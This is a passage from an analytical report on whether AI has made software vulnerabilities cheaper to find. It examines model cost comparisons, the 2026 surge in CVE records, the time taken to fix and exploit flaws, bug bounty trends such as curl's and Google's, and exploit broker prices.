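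Checking a finding is also unusually cheap for smart contracts, because the simulation shows whether the agent has gained money and nobody has to read a report to decide whether the flaw is real. For most other software, cheaper tokens lower the cost of running the model but not the cost of checking its reports. The study measures finding and exploiting a flaw together, so some of the saving may come from building exploits faster.

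Rerunning the benchmark with current models would be useful because the cost per success could still fall, even though the success rate can hardly rise. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability it tried.

### Prices for a fixed level of ability

Another way to measure falling costs is to compare an older model with a cheaper, newer one that performs about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes two such comparisons, each between a Claude model and an open-weight model, and gives the average cost of tasks that both models solved every time.

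| Older model | Later model with similar results | Gap between releases | Cost per task | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | $15.17 and $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | $12.50 and $0.28 | 45 |

Two pairs are too few to establish a yearly trend. If each fall continued at the same rate for a year, the first would reach a factor of 15 and the second about 9,000. The difference reflects pricing more than ability. DeepSeek charges exceptionally little, and a company's price can differ greatly from its computing cost. AISI also calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its bills may have been different.

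We can roughly separate the price of tokens from the number used. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens on its simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost about 71 times as much as DeepSeek per token, but only 45 times as much per task. If the same token prices applied to both kinds of test, DeepSeek used about 1.6 times as many tokens per task as Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer than Opus 4.6.

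These savings may not extend to harder work. On The Last Ones, the 20-hour network exercise, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, and GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, an older model than the one it equalled on short tasks. The cheaper model might therefore fail more often when a company searches a large program, which would reduce the saving.

Open-weight models have since improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open-weight model released in October matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest of AISI's networks.

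None of AISI's comparisons involves searching for unknown flaws in real software. The test by Galea Curmi and Wilde described earlier comes closer to that. In that test, the cost of an hour of human checking per report cancelled out the savings from GPT-5.6 Luna's much lower model cost.

Prices for the most capable models haven't fallen in the same way. Mythos Preview's list price per token is five times that of Claude Opus 4.7. A buyer who moves to the newest model can pay more for each attempt even as older levels of ability get cheaper. The cost per finding falls only if the new model saves enough tokens, failed runs or hours of checking to offset its higher price.

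## What do public records of vulnerabilities and attacks show?

Public records cover far more software than any single search campaign or controlled test. In 2026 they listed more than twice as many new vulnerabilities as the year before, while the usual time to repair or attack a flaw hardly changed. The records can show whether the gains that AI companies report are visible outside those companies. They can't be used to calculate the cost per finding, because they don't include what anyone spent on searching.

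### The surge of 2026

The US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws between January 1 and July 27, 2026, according to *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026 as It Did* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal. Some companies' updates grew much faster than the database.

| Update | Fixes in 2026 | Fixes a year earlier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, July | 1,449 | 309 | 4.7 |
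| Microsoft, July | 642 | not given | nearly 5 |
| Google Chrome, one update | 433 | 11 | 39 |

The Microsoft figure is slightly uncertain, because CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) gives 622. Both figures are about three times the company's previous record of 206, set a month earlier.

The Bloomberg article said that 2026 was on pace to roughly double the 2025 total. At the average daily rate up to July 27, the year would have ended with about 79,000 entries. In a NIST-led review published in November 2026, Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025, which scales to about 47,600 for the whole year. That pace was therefore about 1.7 times the estimated 2025 total, somewhat short of double.

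The prediction still turned out to be too low, because the monthly count kept rising.

| Date | Entries so far in 2026 | Projection for the full year | Multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 27 | 45,207 | 79,000, at the average daily rate | 1.7 |
| Late September | more than 67,000 | 96,000, by unnamed experts | 2.0 |
| October 31 | 89,749 | 108,000, at the average daily rate | 2.3 |
| October 31 | 89,749 | 124,000, if November and December match October | 2.6 |

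Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the September figures from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. At October's rate of 16,949 new records a month, the total would have passed the experts' figure of 96,000 before mid-November.

The count was already growing before AI agents became good at finding vulnerabilities. Greig reports that submissions to the National Vulnerability Database rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, or about 29 percent a year. Another year of that growth would have brought the January to October count to about 51,000, but the actual count was 1.75 times as high. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were only a third higher than a year earlier, close to the old trend, so most of the excess came after March. Both that timing and Epoch AI's count for 21 organisations fit the arrival of stronger models in the spring, but a great deal of new money for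 searching also arrived then.

### Why a count is not a cost

The number of published entries depends on three things, only one of which is the cost of finding a flaw:

CVEs published = (spending on search / cost per finding) × share of findings that get a CVE

From January to October, the left side was 2.3 times as large as a year earlier. If spending had doubled and the share had stayed the same, the cost per finding would have fallen by only 12 percent. If spending had tripled, the cost would have risen by a third. Nobody records the world's total spending on vulnerability research, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

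Chrome's data has the same problem on a smaller scale. Doug Turner, the browser's director of engineering, told Bloomberg that the surge came from better AI models and "a corresponding investment". We don't know the size of that investment, so we can't use the 39-fold increase to calculate how much AI cut the time or cost of finding a vulnerability. The increase is also based on just two updates, and individual updates can differ a lot even in an ordinary year.

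The share of findings that get a CVE can also change. Many organisations can issue CVEs, including software companies, open-source projects and security firms, and each has its own policy on which flaws qualify. When another organisation gains this right, or an existing one automates the work, flaws that would once have gone unlisted get entries. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, a Russian news report, gives the Linux kernel as an example. About 5,000 CVEs from January to August mentioned the kernel, roughly 8 percent of all those disclosed in that period, but Google found none that attackers had used as a zero-day.

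But new issuers can't explain most of the surge. Lbath and colleagues found increases at about two thirds of the largest issuers and in every class of vulnerability. Six issuers accounted for two thirds of the total increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Some mostly report flaws in their own products, while others also issue CVEs for software that others maintain. VulnCheck (2026) describes a flood of submissions to its reporting service, many of them worthless at first, and says the quality improved noticeably after a few months.

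There is also more software to search. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in 2026, including 782 in frameworks for coordinating AI agents. Much of this software is new, so nobody could have found its flaws a few years ago. But flaws in AI-related software make up only about 2.5 percent of the disclosures, so most of the growth has other causes.

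Companies searching their own code seem to be a larger cause. Lbath and colleagues found that the CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew 2.8-fold, compared with at most 1.3-fold in any year between 2019 and 2025. Records from third-party issuers, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew only 1.6-fold, although they had been growing faster than vendors' records before 2026. Vendors always had access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that vendors have gained the most from AI. Google itself reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws. Outsiders reported the other 32, which is still about three times the 11 flaws from all sources in the update a year earlier.

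Some of the new entries come from a backlog of old flaws. From July to October 2026, flaws known to be at least ten years old and rated High or Critical appeared at 6 to 11 times their monthly rate in 2025. The share of old flaws among the dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The count could fall once the backlog is gone, but Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of that by October. They could date most of the kernel records but only 2 to 3 percent of the others, so this evidence covers a small part of software.

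The catalogue also misses many findings. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that companies that run software on their own servers often fix a flaw without requesting a CVE. Only 126 of Project Glasswing's more than 23,000 candidates had become published CVEs when VulnCheck prepared its report for the first half of 2026. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026), participants also identified gaps in how the programme assigns identifiers. For software that rarely gets CVEs, a large fall in the cost of discovery might hardly show up in the records.

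### How many of the new flaws did AI find?

CVE records have no standard field for the tool that found a flaw. Lbath and colleagues counted a record as AI-discovered if its credits, or a list published by an AI lab or vendor, named an AI system or the organisation running it. They counted 268 such records in all of 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026.

That is a large increase, but it's only about 2.6 percent of the year's records. Growth in AI-credited records accounts for about 4 percent of the growth in all records. The true share is probably much higher, because only 43 percent of the 2026 records name any finder, and a person who uses an AI tool may take the credit alone. The records therefore give a minimum for AI's contribution but no useful maximum.

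Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) separately examined disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026, and concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and the types of flaw that people find. It describes the flaws in its AI group as "likely" discovered by AI. Because this grouping is inferred, it may include flaws that AI didn't discover and miss some that it did.

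Half of these flaws allowed remote code execution, in which an attacker can run their own program on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of all other flaws. The two groups also differed on Google's own scale for rating a flaw's risk.

| Google's risk rating | Likely found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| High | 4% | 3% |

Google says that AI agents' higher share of serious flaws probably comes largely from researchers aiming them at critical infrastructure rather than at software in general. People might find a similar mix if they searched only the same programs, so these figures don't show that AI is better than people at finding serious flaws.

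Lbath and colleagues came closer to that comparison by looking at AI-credited records alongside other records from the same issuers. In 2026, about the same share of each group was rated High or Critical. The gap in Google's analysis may therefore come mostly from which software people chose to search. The two analyses don't settle this, because they use different ratings and different rules for deciding what AI found.

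Across the whole catalogue, the share of scored records rated High or Critical rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in July to October 2026. With the mix of issuers held at that of 2025, the share was 38 percent in 2023, 42 percent in 2024, 46 percent in 2025 and 57 percent in July to October 2026, so the rise began before 2025 and sped up after it.

Google's High rating is much harder to get. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google gave this rating to 131 flaws disclosed in January and 350 disclosed in August, only 3 percent of that month's disclosures. Google attributed the increase to more affected vendors and to vendors publishing many fixes at once. A company would calculate a far lower cost per serious flaw using the standard score than using Google's scale, even for the same flaws.

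The records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70 percent of the credits, compared with 51 percent in 2025. This is consistent with the idea that AI tools let more people find a vulnerability, as the CyberScoop reporter did. However, the number of records with a named finder grew by a factor of 2.1 while the number of finders grew by a factor of 2.6, so the average finder was credited with about a fifth fewer records. Beginners probably pulled down the average, and the records don't show how many hours anyone worked.

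### Has the time to fix a flaw changed?

If AI has made vulnerabilities cheaper to find, developers may receive more reports and take longer to fix each one. But AI can also help write patches, which would speed up fixes. Lbath and colleagues compared seven commonly expected consequences of AI-assisted research with public records, including 304,028 CVE records published since 2018, to see which effect was larger.

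To measure the time to fix, they sampled 1,417 of the 14,738 advisories that the Zero Day Initiative has published since 2016. This programme reports flaws found by outside researchers to vendors and normally gives them 120 days to release a fix. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had the highest median in the series, at 148 days, but its data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

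None of the sampled advisories credited an AI system, so this mainly tests whether the surge in new reports has delayed everything else. The deadline may also keep the median steady, because a vendor that could fix a flaw in 30 days has less reason to hurry if it has 120. Repair work could therefore have become much easier without changing the median.

Chrome's public bug tracker gives a second measure. Its median for outside reports was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. These reports may have been easier to handle, perhaps because more included a working demonstration, or they may have described more urgent flaws.

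A median for fixed flaws also leaves out unfixed reports. Lbath and colleagues therefore compared the share of reports fixed in several programmes, some of which predate AI agents.

| Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Google Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| syzbot, Linux kernel fuzzing, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
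| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 5% |

Project Zero's researchers and Big Sleep's AI agent each sent a small number of selected reports, and developers fixed nearly all of them. Developers fixed a much smaller share of the reports that syzbot and Anthropic sent in bulk. Low repair rates for bulk reports predate the current AI tools, since syzbot is an ordinary fuzzing system and its figures are from 2019 to 2023. When developers fix few of the reports, an accepted fix can cost many times as much as a finding. At a 5 percent repair rate, one fix would take 20 reports.

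In the two Anthropic rows, flaws were five times as likely to be repaired when the reports had outside review. If the review caused that difference, it would be a strong reason to pay for it. But the reviewed reports may describe more severe flaws or have been with maintainers for longer, and the programmes cover different software.

### Has the time to attack a flaw changed?

CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its appearance in this catalogue, counting only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. The median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30 percent of each year's entries appeared on or before the day of the CVE record, with no trend.

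The 2026 data cover records published up to mid-July, so they exclude attacks on most of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the larger wave later that year. Attackers may also have exploited some flaws without anyone noticing.

Public exploit code hasn't appeared sooner either. The median delay after the CVE record was 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. This measure is noisy, though. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, says the most common reason VulnCheck rejects a collection of supposed exploits is that it contains no exploit code. Fake AI-written exploits are also common for well-known flaws.

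These results seem to conflict with several widely quoted figures. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports that the average time to exploit a flaw has become negative. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Bloomberg that it had fallen from 72 hours to 24. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives mixed figures from VulnCheck.

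| Source | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Recorded Future | Average time to exploit | 72 hours in 2025 | 24 hours in 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Time from CVE publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 28.93% in 2025 | 23.43% in the first half of 2026 |
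| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from CVE record to CISA listing | 2 to 5 days since 2022 | 2 to 5 days in 2026 |

Most of the fall in Mandiant's figure happened too early for AI discovery to have caused it. The mean dropped by 58 days between 2018 and 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, and by another 12 days after that.

Recorded Future's figure is the hardest to interpret because Leslie's statement doesn't include the number of flaws or the event from which the time is measured. With an average of 24 hours, moving the starting point by a day would change the result greatly.

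The surge in disclosures could account for some of VulnCheck's fall from 120 to 80 days, so the fall isn't clear evidence of faster attacks. When twice as many flaws come out in a year, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are recent, so the typical flaw they exploit will be newer even if they take just as long over each one. It's also uncertain what kind of average VulnCheck's figure is, since Poireault calls it a median and CyberScoop doesn't.

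Lbath and colleagues found a much shorter time (2 to 5 days) than VulnCheck, partly because they excluded flaws that took more than 90 days to reach the catalogue. VulnCheck also uses its own, larger catalogue. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell, although faster attacks would be expected to raise it.

These records don't rule out attackers using AI to move faster. Anthropic has shown Mythos Preview building browser exploits from public patches within hours. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why the records haven't shifted, but the records can't be used to distinguish between them. Defenders may have handled the extra findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using these systems widely or in ways that the catalogues capture.

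### How an average can be negative

Mandiant measures time to exploit from the release of a patch, so the figure is negative if attackers were already using the flaw. Such flaws are zero-days under Google Threat Intelligence Group's definition, which covers only flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available.

Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws at the following times, in days after the patch:

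−60, −5, 1, 9, 20

The mean is −35 / 5 = −7 days, but the median is 1 day, and attacks began after the patch in three of the five cases. Without the first flaw, the mean would be about +6 days. A negative mean therefore doesn't show that attacks usually begin before the patch, because a few long-running secret attacks can outweigh many that begin after it.

The mean can also change when attackers do nothing differently. If the vendor had released the patch for the first flaw 30 days sooner, that flaw's time would have been −30 days and the mean −1 day, so attackers would appear to have slowed down.

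These measures also reveal very little about discovery, because they start from a patch or a CVE record, after somebody has already found the flaw. An attacker who exploits the flaw after that can compare the old and new versions of the program or read the announcement, which is much easier than searching for an unknown flaw. When attackers exploit a flaw before the patch, they or their supplier must have found it, but the records don't show when that search began or how many other searches failed.

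An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and BeyondTrust released a fix in early February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The four days are how long the first group took to turn public information into an attack. They don't include the time Hacktron's agent spent finding the flaw, and they don't depend on how much the search cost.

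Google thinks most of the recent growth in attacks comes from cases like this one. It recorded 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited from January to August 2026, or about 18 a month, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Zero-days rose less, from 8 to 11 a month, although August alone had 22. Google suggests attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches than to discover new flaws. But Bloomberg found no rise in CISA's catalogue up to late July, so the sources disagree on whether attacks have increased at all.

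### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

A low cost per finding would be worth less if AI mostly found flaws that no attacker wanted. VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that people attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the period. One of the 126 CVEs from Project Glasswing had a confirmed attack.

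With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be between about 0.7 and 2.2 percent. VulnCheck's data are therefore consistent with AI-found flaws being anywhere from half as likely to more than one and a half times as likely as other flaws to be attacked.

Attackers had also had less time to exploit the AI-found flaws. CyberScoop points out that Project Glasswing began in April and that Microsoft's and OpenAI's programmes followed in May. A flaw published in June had been public for less than a month at the end of the period, while the typical delay before known exploitation was 80 days, according to VulnCheck. Attackers have probably exploited some of the 1,061 flaws since then.

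The exploitation rate also depends heavily on the catalogue. By Google's count, attackers had exploited 0.23 percent of the vulnerabilities disclosed from January to August. VulnCheck's rate is nearly six times as high. It recorded 495 exploited flaws in six months, including some published in earlier years, while Google recorded 141 in eight months. Comparing VulnCheck's count of attacks on AI-found flaws with Google's overall rate would make AI-found flaws look far more dangerous than others, purely because the two organisations count differently.

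A low exploitation rate doesn't show that the flaws were harmless. When a company finds a flaw in its own code and users install the fix quickly, attackers may never get a chance to use it. The rate could therefore be the same whether a search prevented many attacks or found only flaws nobody would have attacked. Mascellino reports that Google regards the confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

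## What can bug bounties and exploit prices reveal about cost?

Bounty programmes and exploit brokers put a price on individual flaws, which the public catalogues don't. If AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, we would expect hunters to report more of them and buyers to pay less for each. Both have happened in some programmes, but reports and prices also change for reasons unrelated to the cost of searching.

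### Why cheaper searches may not lower the price

A bounty hunter usually gets paid only for being the first to report a valid flaw. Let R be the reward, c the average cost of finding a valid flaw (failed searches included), and d the share of valid reports that duplicate an earlier one. Searching is profitable as long as

R × (1 − d) > c

Suppose the reward is $1,000 and a flaw costs $800 to find. Hunters keep joining until 20 percent of valid reports are duplicates, at which point they only break even. If AI then cuts the cost to $80, the reward stays at $1,000 until the buyer changes it, so more hunters join, and searching remains profitable until 92 percent of valid reports are duplicates.

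| | Reward | Cost of finding a flaw | Share of duplicates at break-even | Valid reports per distinct flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 | $800 | 20% | 1.25 |
| Cost falls tenfold | $1,000 | $80 | 92% | 12.5 |
| Buyer then halves the reward | $500 | $80 | 84% | 6.25 |

If hunters find the same 100 flaws in each case, the buyer pays $100,000 in the first two cases and $50,000 in the third. The cost of finding a flaw fell tenfold, but the price only halved, and hunters filed more reports without finding more flaws. In practice, cheaper searches would also uncover some new flaws, depending on how many were left.

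Bounty payments also depend on the buyer's decisions. A company with a fixed bounty budget may spend the same total no matter how cheap searching becomes. It may also find flaws before outsiders can report them, as Google did with most of those in the Chrome update that had 433 fixes. Bounty records also leave out hunters who searched and found nothing.

### What Google pays

Google awarded more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The total was a record and over 40 percent higher than in 2024. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* notes that the number of researchers rose by only 13 percent and suggests that finding vulnerabilities is becoming far more lucrative.

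Those figures imply that the average researcher received about a quarter more than in 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean more profit, because the researchers may have worked longer hours. They may also have found more serious flaws or looked at products with higher rewards.

The effect of the product is visible in four invitation-only hacking events that Google held that year.

| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
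|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, AI products | more than 70 | more than $400,000 | about $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, cloud products | 130 | $1,600,000 | $12,300 |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| Mexico City, several products | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |

The average payout at Sunnyvale in June was 2.5 times the average at Las Vegas in August, but that doesn't mean the cost of finding flaws fell by the same proportion over the summer. The Sunnyvale event paid out about a third as much as the whole increase in Google's yearly total, so holding one more event like it could noticeably change the trend.

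In spring 2026, Google raised some of its bug bounty rewards and cut others, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The top Android reward rose to $1.5 million, for an attack that takes lasting control of a Pixel phone's security chip without the owner doing anything. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, the new rules favour kinds of flaw that automated tools struggle to find.

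Google cut most of its rewards for Chrome vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports that the base reward for memory errors is now $500, with more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. It also reports that researchers complained that some rewards were a tenth of what they had been. After a surge in AI-driven submissions, Google also began phasing out bonuses it had introduced the year before.

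Google's tenfold cut in some rewards suggests that it now values simple reports less, perhaps because its own tools can find the same flaws cheaply. The cut is not evidence that finding those flaws costs a tenth as much, because Google already paid $500 or $1,000 for most Chrome flaws in the period covered by the 2013 bounty study, long before AI agents could find them.

Another possible reason is the cost of reading the reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer spend half an hour on each finding would cost $128,000. A buyer facing that cost has good reason to discourage reports, whatever the hunters spent on them.

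### When programmes stop accepting reports

CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) said in March that Google's bounty programme for open-source software would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, though the statement it quotes only asks for stronger proof. Invalid AI-generated submissions still overwhelmed the programme's reviewers, and in October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through it, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports* says that Google expects to give an update in early 2027.

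A flood of invalid reports shows that reports have become easy to write, which doesn't mean that flaws have become easy to find. To tell the two apart, we need the share of reports that are valid. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives a baseline from before the flood. About one in six reports on Google's generative AI products led to a fix or other mitigation, and the rate across its other programmes was similar.

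Companies that run bounty programmes for others, including HackerOne and Bugcrowd, have also introduced stricter vetting and AI filters, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said the company had recently seen more AI-assisted submissions of higher quality. Her statement isn't enough to establish a trend, which would require the number of reports and the share that were valid.

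### The rise and end of curl's bounty

curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its bounty programme since its early years. The programme started on HackerOne in April 2019. Five and a half years later it had received 477 reports, of which the team had confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities (15.4 percent) and 92 as plain bugs. Almost all the others were neither.

Hunters had earned $84,260 for 69 vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,220. They received about $500 for a Low severity flaw, $2,500 for a Medium one and almost $5,000 for a High one. Harry Sintonen alone had found 25 of the 69. If he had lost interest, the supply of paid findings could have fallen by a third even if the cost of searching had stayed the same.

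The quality of vulnerability reports to curl fell sharply in 2025. By July, about 20 percent of the year's submissions were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for AI-written reports of invented flaws, and only about 5 percent were genuine vulnerabilities. The number of reports grew from about two a week in the first half of the year to three or four by September (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

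Three or four people worked on each report, typically for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. One report in 20 was valid, so the team spent at least 30 hours per vulnerability. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, that would cost $4,500, nearly four times the average bounty.

curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* reports a final total of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The Stack found only $16,300 in payments on curl's HackerOne profile, probably because a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, had paid most of the rewards. Relying on the profile alone would underestimate the payouts by a factor of six.

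Money was probably part of the reason for the slop, but it can't explain all of it. Other open-source programmes, such as those for Ruby and Rails, also paid bounties, and their hunters could use the same AI models, but HackerOne told Stenberg that these programmes had seen no meaningful increase in reports over the same year.

### After the money stopped

Submissions to curl fell at first after the project ended its bounty and moved its reporting to GitHub. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and then received more reports than before, of much better quality. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the volume in April at about twice the 2025 rate and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 percent. By late May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg's *The pressure*.

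These figures allow a rough estimate of how many real vulnerabilities people reported each month.

| Period | Bounty | Reports per week | Share confirmed | Confirmed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | yes | 1.7 | 15.4% | 1.1 |
| Late 2024 to January 2026 | yes | 2 to 4 | about 5% in 2025 | 0.9 |
| Spring 2026 | no | at least 7 | 15 to 16% | about 5 |

People were therefore reporting over four times as many real vulnerabilities in curl without a reward as they had when the average reward was $1,220. Using the reward as a measure of cost would wrongly imply that finding a flaw had become free.

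More plausibly, AI has made the search cheap enough for people to do it for other reasons, such as curiosity, reputation or advertising a security product. This is good evidence that the cost has fallen, but it doesn't show by how much, because nobody recorded how many hours or tokens the reporters spent, or how many people searched curl and found nothing.

Ending the bounty may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but better AI models probably did more to improve the reports. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same change. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI.

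Good reports still don't always describe vulnerabilities. According to daniel.haxx.se, about 43 percent of curl's reports earlier in 2026 described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, more than twice the share in the bounty's first years. If the share confirmed as vulnerabilities stayed at its April level, about 40 percent were neither, though some of those may have been duplicates.

The monthly number of reports also became a poor guide to how much people were finding. In July, curl took a month off from vulnerability reports, so its official count fell to zero. Stenberg (2026) says in *What the bliss taught us* that the flood of reports had not really slowed for other projects whose security teams he was on.

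By late October, curl was getting about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The project responded by asking people to report Low and Medium severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes this change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. In one week of November, only eight reports arrived and the team confirmed none of them, as Stenberg (2026) notes in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. The cost of searching can't have changed enough within a month to explain such a large drop.

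curl's bounty would also have become much more expensive if it had continued. The project published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Even if all of them had been of Low severity, rewards at the old rates would have come to about $12,000, a seventh of what the programme paid in its first five and a half years. A sponsor with a fixed budget would have had to cut the rewards or pay for fewer flaws.

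### What a leaderboard rank counts

In 2025, an AI system from the start-up XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard, which ranks bug hunters by reputation. Hunters gain reputation from accepted reports and lose it when a programme closes a report as not applicable, so the top rank is good evidence that an AI system can find many flaws that companies accept as real.

A bug bounty ranking doesn't measure cost. An AI company with 400 accepted reports would have the same rank whether it spent $10,000 on models and staff ($25 per report) or $1 million ($2,500 per report). The company could also raise its rank by running more machines, while a person working alone has limited hours.

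A rank also depends on what everyone else does. An AI system could reach first place because the best human hunters took a few months off or moved to programmes that don't count towards the ranking. And finding many easy flaws across hundreds of websites can earn more reputation than finding one difficult flaw in a browser.

### What exploit brokers pay for

Brokers buy working attacks and sell them to customers such as governments. Pesoli and colleagues report that in 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for attacks on iPhones. It offered up to $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for the Safari browser and $3 million for Chrome, and $3 million to $5 million for the messaging apps WhatsApp and iMessage. These advertised offers don't show how many sales took place or at what price.

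The offers also covered much more than a flaw. An attack on a modern phone often combines several flaws, and it has to work reliably without being noticed. The buyer usually wants exclusive use, since the attack loses much of its value once the maker learns of a flaw it uses and fixes it.

The same kind of attack can therefore have very different prices. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*, Google paid $250,000 each for complete attacks that escaped Chrome's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Crowdfense's top offer for Chrome was 12 times as high. A broker may demand a more polished product, which takes extra work to develop, but most of the difference probably comes from secrecy and from what the buyer can do with the attack.

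Even if AI makes flaws much cheaper to find, the price of an attack may barely change. Suppose a hypothetical attack needs three flaws that cost $50,000 each to find, and combining them into a reliable product costs another $500,000. The total cost is $650,000, and the attack sells for $3 million. If AI cuts the cost of finding each flaw to $5,000, the total falls 21 percent, to $515,000. The seller has no reason to lower the price unless competitors can make the same attack.

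Cheaper discovery could push broker prices up. If companies use AI to find and fix most of the flaws in their products, fewer will remain, and those will be harder to combine into an attack. Prices had already multiplied before 2024, which people in the industry attributed to the greater time and difficulty of attacking hardened products. But if AI helps sellers more than defenders, there may be more attacks for sale and prices may fall. A new price list would show only the combined result of these effects.

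Demand for zero-days also depends on the alternatives. An attacker who can get in with a stolen password doesn't need to buy one, so broker prices could fall if passwords became easier to steal.

### Which bounty statistics would help

The most useful figure would be the number of valid, unique reports per researcher-hour, along with the researchers' spending on AI models. Suppose researchers in one programme find 40 flaws in 2,000 hours, and two years later find 120 in 1,500 hours. The number of flaws has tripled, but the time per flaw has fallen from 50 hours to 12.5, a reduction factor of 4. The hours have to include those of researchers who found nothing.

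Most programmes can't measure how long hunters work. Live events like Google's would be the easiest place to start measuring, because the organisers know who took part and for how long. They would also need to ask hunters about preparation, since a hunter could run an AI search for weeks beforehand and submit the results on the first day.

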